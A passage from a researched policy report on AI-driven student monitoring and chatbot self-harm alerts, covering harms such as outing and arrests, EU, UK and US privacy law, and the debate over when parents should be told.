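An alert can also harm a student by reaching its intended recipients. In the Vancouver screenshots, at least six students had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with gender dysphoria. The alerts may have revealed their sexual orientation or gender identity to school officials without their consent. Another student had described transphobic slurs and racist bullying in a survey form whose unknown creator falsely promised confidentiality.

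The public schools of Durham, North Carolina, tried the monitoring software Gaggle in 2021. An LGBTQ+ advocate later told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to their unsupportive family. Glenn Thompson, then in his final year, told the board about a teacher who had promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health. Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private that a classmate had disclosed. Thompson said nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known about the pilot. Most staff found the software helpful, according to the district's surveys, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it. The district decided the software was not worth the risk of outing students or eroding their relationships with adults.

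Nothing in the advocate's account suggests that the self-harm alert was a false positive. A human reviewer could have confirmed the alert and still had no way of knowing how the family would react.

In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 29 per cent of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or an LGBTQ+ student they knew, compared with 13 per cent of all students, according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms* (2022). The share of students actually outed must be lower, because a whole year group may know about the same case. LGBTQ+ students probably also know more LGBTQ+ classmates, which would widen the gap between the two figures. Laird and colleagues found that outing was no more common in the 2024–25 school year than in the year before.

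Defenders of monitoring reply that the worst outcome of not looking is a death. This argument is especially strong for LGBTQ+ teenagers, who are more likely than their peers to have suicidal thoughts. School staff have also described learning from alerts that a student was in danger when nobody else had noticed. But the argument assumes that the adults who receive an alert will make the student safer.

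Monitoring does not ensure that schools respond adequately to harassment. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. In 2024, a nonbinary student at the high school died by suicide after relentless bullying by classmates. Federal investigators found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment.

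Chatbot alerts could also out a teenager to their parents. OpenAI leaves the conversation out of its notices to parents, which makes this less likely, but a frightened parent will probably ask what the conversation was about.

### Police, jail and hospital

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through an account tied to her school email when they teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. One of them asked about her plans for Thursday, and she answered with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The school's monitoring software flagged the joke, and she was arrested that morning.

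The girl's family says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and that her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychologist to assess her. Her mother told Lurye that the comments were wrong and stupid but that the context showed they were no threat.

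Human reviewers filter out many false alarms, as companies often point out in response to such cases, but many others still reach schools, according to the Lawrence records. The girl's school used Gaggle, which advertises human review of every alert, so a reviewer had presumably seen the joke and passed it on. Reviewers also have no control over what happens after they pass on an alert. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

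Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said that the school system had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". Adults in Tennessee did choose the arrest and the strip search, but a company that sells alerts to schools can foresee that some schools will have to pass those alerts to the police.

Some schools involve the police before staff can treat an incident as a teachable moment. LA School Report described GoGuardian flags going automatically to school police, including at night and on weekends. Social platforms can contact the police too. After a girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story, Snapchat's automated detection flagged it and the company alerted the FBI. Her lawyer said she was arrested at school within hours.

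In the 2022 survey, 44 per cent of teachers said that the police had contacted students because of monitoring. A single case can lead many teachers to say yes, so this figure does not measure a student's chance of being contacted. Laird and colleagues found in 2024 that police involvement and monitoring outside school hours had fallen since 2022. The following year's survey found that the consequences for students had mostly levelled off or fallen slightly.

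An alert about suicide can also bring in the authorities. The 72 involuntary hospitalisations in Polk County took place under Florida's Baker Act, which lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a "really high number" of children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging, though he gave no figure.

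The argument about preventing a death is strongest in these cases. A frightening night in hospital is far better than no help for a student who is about to attempt suicide, but it may teach a student who only wrote a bleak poem never to tell an adult how she feels. Nobody has published how many of the 72 were in each situation.

### What teenagers stop writing

Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, was so "freaked out" when she learned about Gaggle that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye.

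The Center for Democracy & Technology warned in 2021 that monitoring significantly discourages students from expressing themselves, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021).

A district could test that warning by comparing how often students searched for help with depression or abuse before and after it told them about the monitoring. But it would need to keep the search logs that worry students, and a fall in searches might only mean that students had switched to their phones.

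At least some students look for ways around the software. A Vancouver counsellor who thought Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm also said that "students find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". If that is common, the software will tend to miss students who have something to hide and a second device. But teenagers who know they are monitored do not always say less. The Highline student used Gaggle to ask for help.

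A school can't solve this problem by keeping the monitoring secret. The Durham student confided in a teacher without knowing about Gaggle and felt betrayed afterwards. In any case, 87 per cent of students in the 2025 survey said their school monitored online activity.

Monitoring may also stop people from talking to student journalists. Administrators in Lawrence, Kansas, agreed to exempt student journalists from Gaggle monitoring to protect confidential reporting material. Nine current and former students later sued the district, alleging that it never honoured the exemption (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

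The loss could be greater with chatbots. In the 2025 survey, 42 per cent of students said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support during the past school year. If alerts to parents drive some of these teenagers away from chatbots, a few might talk to a counsellor instead, which could be an improvement, but others might talk to no one.

### Were school accounts ever private?

Patterson responds to worries like Zoe Reiland's by saying that school devices aren't the place for unlimited self-exploration. He says the school will be liable if a student's exploration turns into a threat.

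Many districts warn students that they are monitored. The Marana school district in Arizona, for example, tells students that it scans all their email and may discipline them for what it finds. In *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, Dunn (2026) thinks a school can reasonably forbid inappropriate emails on its accounts, but objects to how far Marana went with a student known as N. M.

N. M. asked his mother what to do about a bad grade in English. She suggested talking to the teacher, so he began an email on his school laptop, typing and deleting several jokes. In the last one, which he read aloud to his mother, he threatened to shoot up the school unless he got a better grade. He never sent or saved it. The principal called less than an hour later, and the school suspended him despite his spotless record. His family sued, and the case is before an Arizona trial court.

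Dunn thinks N. M. has a strong case because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021) that schools have very limited power to punish what students say off campus. That ruling may not settle whether the school could read the draft at all, or whether it could have read it and only phoned his mother. In a similar dispute in Lawrence, a judge has allowed claims against the district to proceed under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches. The Lawrence Times reported the ruling in *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*, and Schneider says a jury trial is set for January 2027.

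Lightspeed, another monitoring company, goes further than Patterson. According to the Knight Institute's *School surveillance systems threaten student privacy*, the company says that the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law, requires schools to monitor activity on their devices. O'Daffer and colleagues say the act requires web filters, which block certain content. They treat scanning a student's activity and reporting it under her name as separate and more invasive.

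Whatever the courts decide, "never private" is a weak reply to people who did not know about the monitoring or could not avoid it. Half of parents in the 2025 survey either thought their child's school did not monitor students or weren't sure. Marana requires every student to open a school-managed Google account, even those who turn down the laptop. Zoe Reiland's father asked the district to let her use her own computer at school, and it refused. A friend who writes to a student from a personal account has not agreed to the school's rules.

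### Unequal monitoring and unequal flags

Schools monitor the devices they issue much more often than the ones students own. In the 2025 survey, 90 per cent of teachers whose schools monitor students said that the schools monitored school-issued devices, and 29 per cent said that they monitored personal ones. THE Journal reported figures of 71 and 16 per cent for 2021, though the two surveys may not have counted the same group of teachers.

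O'Daffer and colleagues infer that students who rely on school devices, often because their families have less money, are monitored more closely, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) contains the same argument. This seems likely, because a student with her own laptop can keep private matters off the school's. But neither group measured how much data the software actually collects from richer and poorer students. Extending monitoring to everyone's personal devices would be an unattractive way to narrow the gap. Laird and colleagues found that students at schools that already monitor personal devices were more likely to report police contact and several other consequences.

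Surveys have also measured differences in what happens to students:

- In 2024, 33 per cent of students with a formal disability support plan got in trouble for how they reacted when adults confronted them about flagged behaviour, compared with 27 per cent of other students.
- In 2022, 56 per cent of LGBTQ+ students said that they or an LGBTQ+ student they knew had got in trouble for visiting a website or saying something inappropriate online. The figure for other students was 44 per cent.
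- More Black and Hispanic students reported discipline, according to EdSurge's *Surveillance Tools Are Supposed To Keep Students Safe* (2022).
- Special education teachers, and teachers at schools that receive federal money for poorer pupils, more often knew of a student whom the police had contacted after a flag, Education Week (2023) reported.

These figures don't show that the software is biased. The disability gap arises in a confrontation after the flag. The other gaps could come from biased flags, harsher discipline, more time spent on monitored devices, or a mix of these.

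O'Daffer and colleagues also warn that the software may wrongly flag some groups more often than others. They base this on research showing that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are biased against groups that are not white. They did not test any monitoring product for this bias. A congressional investigation found that four leading suppliers did not know whether their software disproportionately targeted marginalised students, according to *Members of Congress Release New Report on Risks of Student Activity Monitoring*.

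A fair test of whether the software wrongly flags LGBTQ+ students more often than others would compare how often it flags students in each group who are not at risk. Counting all alerts by group would not be enough, because LGBTQ+ teenagers have suicidal thoughts more often, so even accurate software would flag more of them.

The same flag can have a much more serious consequence for immigrant students. Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* refers to several recorded cases of immigration officers contacting students after monitoring software flagged their activity.

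### Where each harm begins

More accurate software would prevent only some of these harms. The table shows which stage causes each harm and what would change if every alert were correct.

| Stage | Harm | If every alert were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Teenagers stop searching or confiding; those with only a school device have less privacy | No change |
| Classification | The software treats a joke or an essay as a danger, possibly more often for some groups | The harm would end |
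| Human review | Strangers read private writing | They would read only about students at risk and the people who write to them |
| Storage | A leak exposes students' records | A leak would expose fewer students, but all of them would be vulnerable |
| Delivery of the alert | Staff or family learn that a student is gay or transgender | Students at risk could still be outed |
| Response | Suspension, arrest or a traumatic psychiatric examination | Jokes would no longer lead to arrest, but a student in a real crisis could still face the police |

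## What does the law already require?

A student harmed by monitoring may have strong legal rights or almost none, depending on where she lives, how old she is and who runs the software. In Europe, one general law covers nearly every organisation that handles a teenager's data. The United States has separate laws for young children and for school records, and some states have their own, but these may not cover a 15-year-old. Legislators wrote few of these rules with self-harm alerts in mind, so regulators and courts often have to work out how the rules apply to them.

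### The UN's test for surveillance

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children's privacy and also obliges governments to protect children from violence. In General Comment 25, adopted on 4 February 2021, the committee that oversees the treaty explained how both duties apply online. A general comment guides governments on how to interpret a treaty and put it into practice (Power Law Africa, *UN Committee adopts General Comment on children’s digital rights*, 2021). It isn't binding in itself, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. The United States has never ratified the Convention.

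The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wrote that nobody should conduct digital surveillance of children "routinely, indiscriminately or without the child's knowledge". Children should have a right to object to surveillance in commercial, educational and care settings, and those who monitor them should always consider the least intrusive way to achieve their purpose. Any interference with a child's privacy also needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and must be proportionate, respect data minimisation and serve the child's best interests.

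Most of the American school products would probably fail this test. Nearly all the companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied monitored students around the clock, which is routine in the ordinary sense of the word. In districts that require a school account, such as Marana, students have no real way to object.

The committee applied its limits to the surveillance and automated processing themselves, not only to the resulting alerts. A supporter of monitoring could argue that software which ignores almost everything it scans is hardly indiscriminate. The supporter could also cite the committee's call, in the same document, for governments to protect children from online abuse and the promotion of self-harm, and its warning against privacy laws that arbitrarily limit a child's right to protection. But the committee also noted that badly designed safety monitoring may stop a child from reaching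 a helpline or searching for sensitive information.

The committee expects parents' monitoring to be proportionate and to suit the child's growing maturity, which implies that a 16-year-old should get more privacy than a nine-year-old. It also wants children to be able to use online counselling without a parent's consent.

### What the GDPR asks of a self-harm classifier

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has been the EU's main privacy law since 2018. It also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. People who exchange messages with an account's owner have the same rights under the GDPR as the owner.

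An organisation needs one of six legal bases before it processes anyone's personal data. Consent is the best known, but it is poorly suited to monitoring. When an online service relies on consent, children can give it themselves from age 16, though a country can lower this to as young as 13. The age is 16 in Germany and 15 in France. A parent has to consent for younger children. The age limit doesn't apply when an organisation relies on a different legal basis.

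Consent also has to be freely given, and a student who needs an account for her homework can hardly refuse. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board that had used facial recognition to take attendance in a class of 22 students. Their families had agreed, but the authority held that the consent was invalid because students depend on their school.

A public school would more plausibly argue that monitoring is part of its public task, and a company would argue that it has a legitimate interest in users' safety. The company must then weigh that interest against the rights of the people whose messages it reads, giving particular weight to children's rights. Either could also rely on someone's "vital interests", which in practice means their life. That covers a reviewer who finds a suicide note and calls an ambulance, but it is a much weaker argument for scanning everyone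 else's messages to find the note.

The GDPR also prohibits the processing of data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this prohibition broadly. In 2022 it held that the prohibition covers data from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data, even though the medicines may be for someone other than the buyer. By the same reasoning, a self-harm score is health data even if the student is well.

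Few of the exceptions suit a classifier that scans everyone. Explicit consent has the problems already described, and the other person in a chat has usually not given it. The vital-interests exception for health data applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Another exception covers a "substantial public interest", but it requires a law that authorises the processing and protects the people affected. Whether a self-harm classifier is legal in an EU country may therefore depend on whether that country has passed such a law.

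These rules have kept some detection out of Europe. In 2017 Facebook launched software to find suicidal posts, but not in the EU. When Instagram brought part of the technology to the EU and Britain in 2020, the software could make a worrying post less visible, but it did not refer the post to reviewers who might contact the emergency services. Instagram cited data protection law as the reason. People who favour detection can fairly count this as a drawback of the GDPR, although nobody has measured whether the missing referrals led to any deaths.

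The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A message telling a parent that their daughter may be suicidal seems significant enough. The rule doesn't apply if a human reviewer makes the decision, but the review has to be more than a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. If a school acts on every high "wellness" score, the company that supplies the scores could therefore be making automated decisions too. Solely automated decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

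Before an organisation starts processing that is likely to be high-risk, it must also carry out an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to people's rights and how the organisation will reduce them. The law lists large-scale processing of health data as an example, so a self-harm classifier on a social platform would need an assessment, and a district-wide school system almost certainly would too. If the assessment shows that high risks would remain, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing. It doesn't have to publish the assessment.

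A student in the EU can ask to see a risk score about her and have it corrected if it is wrong. She can also object to processing of her data that is based on a public task or a legitimate interest, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Preventing her suicide might well qualify, but keeping an alert from three years ago about a short story probably wouldn't.

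The AI Act, the EU's separate law on artificial intelligence, adds little here. It bans AI that infers emotions in schools, but only from biometric data such as faces or voices, and it makes an exception for safety. Its list of high-risk uses in education includes software that detects cheating in exams but doesn't mention self-harm. Companies whose systems are on the list have until 2 December 2027 to meet the main duties, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval of that delay in June.

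### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments are not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the Parliament's political groups were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

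The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same record could be personal for one organisation but not for another that had no means of identifying the person. This may be the most important proposed change for monitoring companies, because a company that stored students' writing under code numbers might have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The member states decided in the Council to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an earlier Council draft had also dropped a proposal to loosen the limits on automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still wants the EU to reject the whole package.

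The package would also create an exception that lets AI developers process sensitive data. In a 2026 draft, the Council of the EU limited this to "incidental and residual" processing, where a developer did not set out to collect such data. A self-harm classifier is designed to detect health data, so the exception wouldn't cover it. Another draft excluded data collected through prompts when companies develop AI models, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported. If the final law includes that exclusion, a chatbot company could not use the exception to train a model on what teenagers tell its chatbot. Both drafts came before the October agreement, and the Parliament may want something different.

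### Britain's safeguarding rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its own legislation makes it easier to justify risk detection. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to process health data to protect someone under 18 from physical, mental or emotional harm, if the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation may do this without consent if the child can't give it, if the organisation can't reasonably be expected to obtain it, or if asking would undermine the protection. It must also keep a policy document that explains how it follows the rules.

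The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, made safeguarding a child a "recognised legitimate interest". A company that relies on this ground no longer has to weigh its own interest against the child's. The processing must still be necessary, and the company must still meet the conditions for health data. State schools can't use this ground for their official work, but they can rely on their public task.

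The 2025 act also relaxed the limits on automated decisions, except for decisions based on health data. An automated self-harm alert that has a significant effect therefore still needs explicit consent or a legal basis in the substantial public interest.

Online services likely to be used by under-18s must also consider the Children's Code, a set of 15 standards that took full effect in September 2021. The code makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and calls for high privacy settings by default. A service should switch off profiling unless it has a compelling reason to use it, and preventing self-harm could plausibly be one. The service should show the child an obvious sign while a parent is monitoring their activity, so a single notice when the family sets up the controls may not be enough.

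The regulator and the courts take the code into account when they apply data protection law, but it is not a separate law with its own penalties. The code doesn't cover schools, and whether it covers a company that works for them depends on how much control the company has over the data.

Enforcement can be mild. In 2024 the regulator reprimanded but did not fine a school in Essex that had introduced facial recognition for canteen payments without an impact assessment.

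### Why American coverage is uneven

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, requires commercial online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. The law applies if the service is directed at children or knows that a user is that young.

The Federal Trade Commission strengthened the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave most companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. A company must now have a written policy on why it collects children's data, why it needs to keep it and when it will delete it, and can't keep it indefinitely. It also needs a written security programme, with a named person in charge, a risk assessment at least once a year and regular testing. Parents have to give separate consent before a company shares data with third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the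 service. The commission does not regard training AI as integral.

COPPA's requirements for a deletion date and an annual security assessment would help protect a file of suicide alerts, but the law stops applying when a child turns 13, around the age when this kind of monitoring starts to matter most for most children. It also protects younger students less than it appears to. Cai (2026) points out in *Beyond the Classroom* that schools can consent on parents' behalf, so Gaggle doesn't need to ask the parents directly.

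The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers school records, whatever the student's age. A school normally needs a parent's written consent to share records that identify a student. However, it can treat a contractor as a "school official" if the contractor does work the school would otherwise do itself, under the school's direct control. Cai calls this a loophole that gives Gaggle broad access without parental consent. The exception has a practical purpose, since a school could hardly use an outside email provider if every parent had a veto. FERPA also bars the contractor from using the records for its own purposes. But it doesn't require an impact assessment, an accuracy test or a date for deleting alerts, and a student can't sue a school for violating it.

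Rights under FERPA belong to the parents until the student turns 18. Collins, Park and colleagues (2021) concluded in *The Privacy and Equity Implications of Using Self-Harm Monitoring Technologies* that a school would very likely have to let parents inspect what monitoring software had collected about their child. This gives parents a useful check on the school, but they could also learn from a student's writing that she is gay and afraid of their reaction.

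Disability law may protect a student whom the software has flagged. Collins and colleagues argue that a school that flags a student for self-harm is treating her as someone with a mental illness. Federal law prohibits discrimination against people perceived as disabled, even without a diagnosis. A school that suspended or excluded a student because of the flag could be breaking that law.

States have filled some of the gaps. California's 2014 student privacy law, which many other states have copied, bars education companies from selling students' data or using it for targeted advertising. It covers students of all ages through the end of high school. The law mainly limits what companies do with the data, and schools can still buy monitoring services.

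Collins and colleagues explain that another California law requires a district to notify parents and hold a hearing before it starts to monitor students' social media, even if the posts are public. The district must also let students see what it has gathered, and destroy the records within a year after a student leaves or turns 18. The law doesn't cover school email or documents, where Gaggle does most of its work.

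### Challenges in court

The US Constitution restricts public schools but not private companies acting on their own. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), a Fourth Amendment case, the Supreme Court held that a school search must be justified from the start and reasonable in scope. A school would usually need some reason to suspect a student before searching that student's bag, but a classifier searches every student's data without needing a reason to suspect any of them.

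Districts can cite Supreme Court precedents from 1995 and 2002, which allowed schools to drug-test students who played sports or joined other competitive activities, without individual suspicion. But those students had chosen the activity, and the tests looked only for drugs. A student can't easily choose to have no school account, and the software may read her diary.

Lower courts have disagreed about digital searches. Cai contrasts *State v. Gaul*, which upheld the scanning of emails on a school's servers because the students had been told about it, with *R.S. v. Minnewaska*, which recognised a student's privacy in personal social media messages. The rulings may conflict less than they seem to, because the cases also differ in who controlled the account. Neither settles whether a school may scan its own accounts while students are at home. Collins and colleagues report that about three-quarters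 of the incidents that monitoring software flagged in Minneapolis took place outside school hours, so a ruling on this question could affect most alerts.

The students' lawsuit in Lawrence, Kansas, may produce such a ruling. The students sued in August 2025 for damages and a permanent end to the use of Gaggle, FindLaw reported. The school board had renewed the contract in July 2024 after rejecting a demand from the students' lawyer to stop, according to The Budget (2025), the high school's student newspaper.

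Early in the case, the students requested an emergency order to stop the district from preventing the newspaper's coverage of the lawsuit. The US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2025) denied the request, partly because the district had already withdrawn its ban. The request did not concern the monitoring itself.

The district then argued that much of the case was over because it no longer used Gaggle. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* reported that the district had let the contract run out in the summer of 2025. The district had also bought a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a vote or a public announcement. Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected the argument in spring 2026. She wrote that, apart from changing suppliers, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior",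 according to The Lawrence Times. She removed the school board and two administrators from the case but left the constitutional claims against the district in place.

Vratil also dismissed claims by students who had graduated for an order against the district and a declaration of their rights, because the monitoring no longer affected them (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*). This is a problem for any student who wants to change a school's policy through the courts, since someone who sues at 16 may well have left before the trial.

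The students have won a dispute over public records. The district had taken months to answer their requests for documents about the switch to ManagedMethods, and the court ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees. Schneider reported that, at the end of September 2026, the main case was still on course for its January trial. The court has not yet decided whether the monitoring is constitutional.

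N. M.'s suit against the Marana district, over the joke he deleted from an unsent email, is also pending in federal court in Arizona. EFF, a digital rights group, filed a brief that cites the Lawrence case and argues that using a school laptop or email account does not automatically put a student "on campus" (EFF, 2025). If the court agrees, the school would have much less power to punish what N. M. wrote at home.

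### The same alert in three legal systems

Suppose a 15-year-old uses her school account one evening to tell a friend that she doesn't want to be alive any more. The friend goes to another school and replies from a personal account. A classifier flags the exchange, an employee of the monitoring company reads it, and the school counsellor receives an alert with both names.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
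| May the school scan her account before there is any sign of danger? | Only with a legal basis and an exception for health data, which usually means a suitable national law | Probably, under the safeguarding rules, if the scanning is necessary and proportionate | No federal privacy statute prevents it; the constitutional question is open |
| Must anyone assess the risks beforehand? | Yes | Yes | Federal privacy law doesn't require it |
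| What can she do about the record? | Ask to see it, correct it or, in some cases, delete it; object to the processing | Much the same | Her parents can inspect it and ask for corrections until she is 18 |
| What rights does her friend have? | The same basic rights as she has | The same basic rights as she has | Few; FERPA treats him as an outsider to her school |
| Does it matter that she is 15? | Only if the organisation relies on consent: she could give it alone in France but not in Germany | Only for consent, which she can give to an online service from 13 | Yes, she is too old for COPPA |

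The counsellor could probably call the girl's family under all three systems. European law allows organisations to use personal data to save a life, and FERPA has an exception for health or safety emergencies. The systems differ mainly in what the school had to do before it found the message and what it must do with the record afterwards.

If the girl had written the same words to a chatbot at home, the school rules would not apply. The GDPR or its British version would apply directly to the chatbot company, and the Children's Code would also apply in Britain. In the United States, she would depend largely on the company's promises, consumer protection law and her state's laws.

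### Laws that push towards detection

Some laws encourage or require schools and companies to look for signs of danger. The Lawrence school district says it continued monitoring partly to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The act requires schools that receive federal discounts on internet access to filter content and monitor minors' online activity. But Congress added a clause stating that nothing in the act requires anyone to track an identifiable person's internet use, so a district can comply without sending students' names to administrators.

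Collins and colleagues noted in 2021 that the Federal Communications Commission had never explained how much monitoring the act requires, and that districts interpreted it very differently. A district that is cautious or swayed by a sales pitch may therefore buy more than it needs. Legislators have also sometimes funded a particular product. North Carolina made $1 million of its coronavirus relief money available for schools to buy Gaggle's software.

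England's rules are more direct. Schools must take into account government guidance to have appropriate filtering and monitoring. The guidance allows simpler methods, such as staff watching screens, but a head teacher who had no monitoring would find it hard to defend that choice after a student's death.

Online services in the United States must report apparent images of child sexual abuse once they know about them. Since 2024 they must also report the enticement of children, which includes much grooming. They don't have to search for either, so a company that doesn't look may have nothing to report. The EU bars its members from imposing a general duty to monitor users, but its Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. The EU also has separate, much-disputed rules on scanning private messages for abuse. Britain's Online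 Safety Act requires services to protect children from content that promotes suicide or self-harm, which is hard to do without some way to find that content.

New York and California go further for chatbots that act as companions. Since November 2025, New York has required their operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California has required a similar protocol since January 2026 and lets people sue if a violation injures them. From July 2027, operators there must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without personal information about users. Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for detection or requires operators to alert parents. How far the laws cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT will depend on how courts read their definitions of a companion.

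Parents' constitutional rights are another source of pressure in the United States. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the Supreme Court recognised parents' right to take part in decisions about their children's mental health and education (AALRR, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Portions of AB 1955 SAFETY Act*, 2026). The challengers argued that California policies stopped school staff from telling parents about a child's gender identity without the child's consent (Education Week, 2026). In June, a federal appeals court relied on the decision to block parts of a California law on the same subject.

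Neither ruling was about monitoring software. But if a counsellor receives a self-harm alert showing that a student is transgender and frightened of her father, a school that keeps the alert from him may now face a constitutional claim. The UN committee, by contrast, wrote that protecting a child's privacy can be vital when a parent is the threat.

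## What say should the teenager have, and when should parents be told?

Except in a few areas, the law lets schools and companies decide when to tell parents that a teenager may be in danger, and how much say the teenager has. OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy. Some parents and officials believe parents have a right to know. A group of researchers who design safety tools with young people wants teenagers to control the detection themselves, because they are unlikely to seek help from a system they don't trust.

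### Safety before privacy

Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company prioritises safety over privacy and freedom for teenagers because AI is new and powerful and minors need significant protection. If a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents. If it can't reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities.

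In the same post, Altman argues that conversations with AI deserve the kind of legal protection that people have when they talk to a doctor or a lawyer. But in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alert parents when their teenager was not in danger, and said that this was better than staying silent.

In practice, the rule is narrower than Altman's wording because OpenAI alerts only parents who have linked their accounts to their teenager's. A 14-year-old who never links her account has more privacy from her parents, but less protection, than the rule suggests.

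In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), Vaishnavi J, who used to run youth policy at Meta and now advises companies, doubts that safety and privacy conflict as much as Altman suggests. In one of the article's examples, a teenager tells a chatbot that she is lonely. A sympathetic reply that encourages her to see people offline may help her without anyone else finding out. If the chatbot abruptly changes the subject, she may look for comfort somewhere riskier. This is a good argument about loneliness, but it is less useful when a teenager has described how she plans to die.

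### A parent's right to know

When Instagram announced its search alerts, Ohio Attorney General Dave Yost urged parents across the state to sign up for supervision, saying they "can't possibly know everything their kids are doing" (Ohio Attorney General, *Yost Encourages Parents to Sign Up for Supervision Tools*, 2026).

The practical case for telling parents is strong because a parent can lock away medicines, sit up with a child all night and take her to a doctor in the morning. Parents who look through chat histories also sometimes find danger themselves. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of what parents and teenagers write about AI companions on Reddit, includes a parent who found encouragement toward suicide in their daughter's chats.

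The same study suggests that parents and teenagers see these chatbots very differently. Teenagers mentioned benefits more often than parents did (40 per cent against 4 per cent), and one credited a chatbot with pulling them out of depressive spirals. People who post on Reddit aren't typical of either group. Still, a parent who has heard only the worst stories may react to an alert by banning a chatbot that was helping their child.

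*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study of parents' and experts' views, reports that parents also want to be told about more than experts think they should be. One participant warned that strict parental rules about AI could backfire.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, also warned that Instagram's alerts to parents "could do more harm than good", according to Radio Generation's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*. DESIblitz reported that the charity's chief executive, Andy Burrows, criticised the announcement as clumsy and risky.

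### Teenagers in control

Park, Akter and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* that parental monitoring may shield teenagers from some risks but damages family trust. They want tools that help teenagers recognise and handle danger themselves. They accept that teenagers without guidance manage online risks less well than adults do, so they favour parents and teenagers working together over leaving teenagers alone.

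One of their studies gives a reason to ask teenagers about their lives instead of only reading their messages. The researchers surveyed 173 people aged 13 to 21, who then uploaded their private Instagram messages and marked the risky ones. The group that reported the most self-harm offline marked mostly sexual conversations as unsafe, and none of those conversations contained self-harm content. A classifier built to detect talk of self-harm would probably have missed this group.

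Parents and teenagers can find it hard to work together on privacy. In another study, 19 pairs of parents and teenagers tried an app that let each see which apps the other had installed and what data those apps could use. Both groups liked the openness, and it started conversations about privacy. But the parents were uncomfortable giving up control, and the teenagers felt it was not their place to check on their parents.

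Park and colleagues acknowledge that many of their projects are unfinished. They haven't yet shown that teenagers who control their own risk detection are more likely to get help, which is the claim that matters most for their view.

### Where the three views part

Few people in this debate would hide an imminent suicide attempt from every adult, but they disagree about less severe cases. Participants in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* thought explicit talk of self-harm or suicide justified telling parents, but ordinary sadness or loneliness did not. Some proposed that the AI respond to a fleeting mention with a hotline number and alert parents only after repeated disclosures.

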